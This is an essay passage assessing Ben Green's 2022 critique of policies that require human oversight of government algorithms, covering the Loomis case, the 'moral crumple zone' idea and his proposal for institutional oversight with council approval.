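Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules like these start from a false assumption. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven precisely defines "meaningful". (The survey predates the final AI Act and the UK's new test.)

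His first objection is that people cannot do what the policies require. Officials with discretion to overrule an algorithm may use that discretion badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm doesn't reliably help, since explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

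Green also criticises guidance from European and British regulators suggesting that a decision counts as automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. The benefits officer's case supports this criticism. The system makes only four errors a day, so if a regulator expected the officer to overturn 5 per cent of its recommendations, or ten a day, at least six of those reversals would be mistaken.

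The first objection is too sweeping, though. People who classified birds with an AI's help did better than either the people or the AI did alone, and Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Reviewers can help where they have information the system lacks. But the evidence is mixed, so an agency shouldn't assume that its own reviewers will help.

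Green's second objection is that these policies make faulty systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, because the judges kept their discretion over sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

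Relying on human oversight also makes the reviewer a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they have little control over. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the suppliers had far more control than the investigators over whether the police used it.

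### Would Green's proposal survive his own objections?

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify a system before adopting it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be prohibited however accurate the system became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system could largely or entirely take over decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy, people alone would make it. In intermediate cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the system only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

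An agency that wanted to rely on human review would also have to show that its reviewers could do the job. Green suggests running experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who will use the system, and monitoring it once it is in use. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

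The proposal permits all four responses, but the agency must justify any of the first three. It could keep reviewers if it could show that they helped, automate if the system was good enough and the decision suited to automation, or give people the parts that need discretion. Otherwise it could not use the system.

This deals with much of Green's first objection, because the agency could no longer assume that human review works. But an experiment before adoption tests officers while the system is still new to them. The benefits officer might have passed in her first month and failed a year later. To keep the test short, researchers would also have to include more errors than she normally sees, which would make her catch rate look higher than it is in her normal work. Green's plan for later monitoring includes tracking reversals, which can reveal racial disparities but not whether the reversals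 were right. The agency would have to keep measuring the catch rate and the false-override rate.

His second objection is harder to answer. He concedes that effective human oversight could make an unjust system look more legitimate, and a council's approval could do the same. Councillors would read a report by the agency that wants the system, and few of them could check its figures. After approving several systems that seemed to work well, they might read the next report less carefully and become reviewers in name only.

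Still, a council is better placed than the benefits officer. It would consider a few systems a year instead of 200 claims a day, and it could hire experts and hear from opponents with a reason to look for faults. Blame for a bad system would also fall on the leaders who proposed and approved it. The council could make each approval expire after a year unless the agency produced new measurements of the system's errors and its reviewers' performance, so that an early approval wouldn't protect a system indefinitely.
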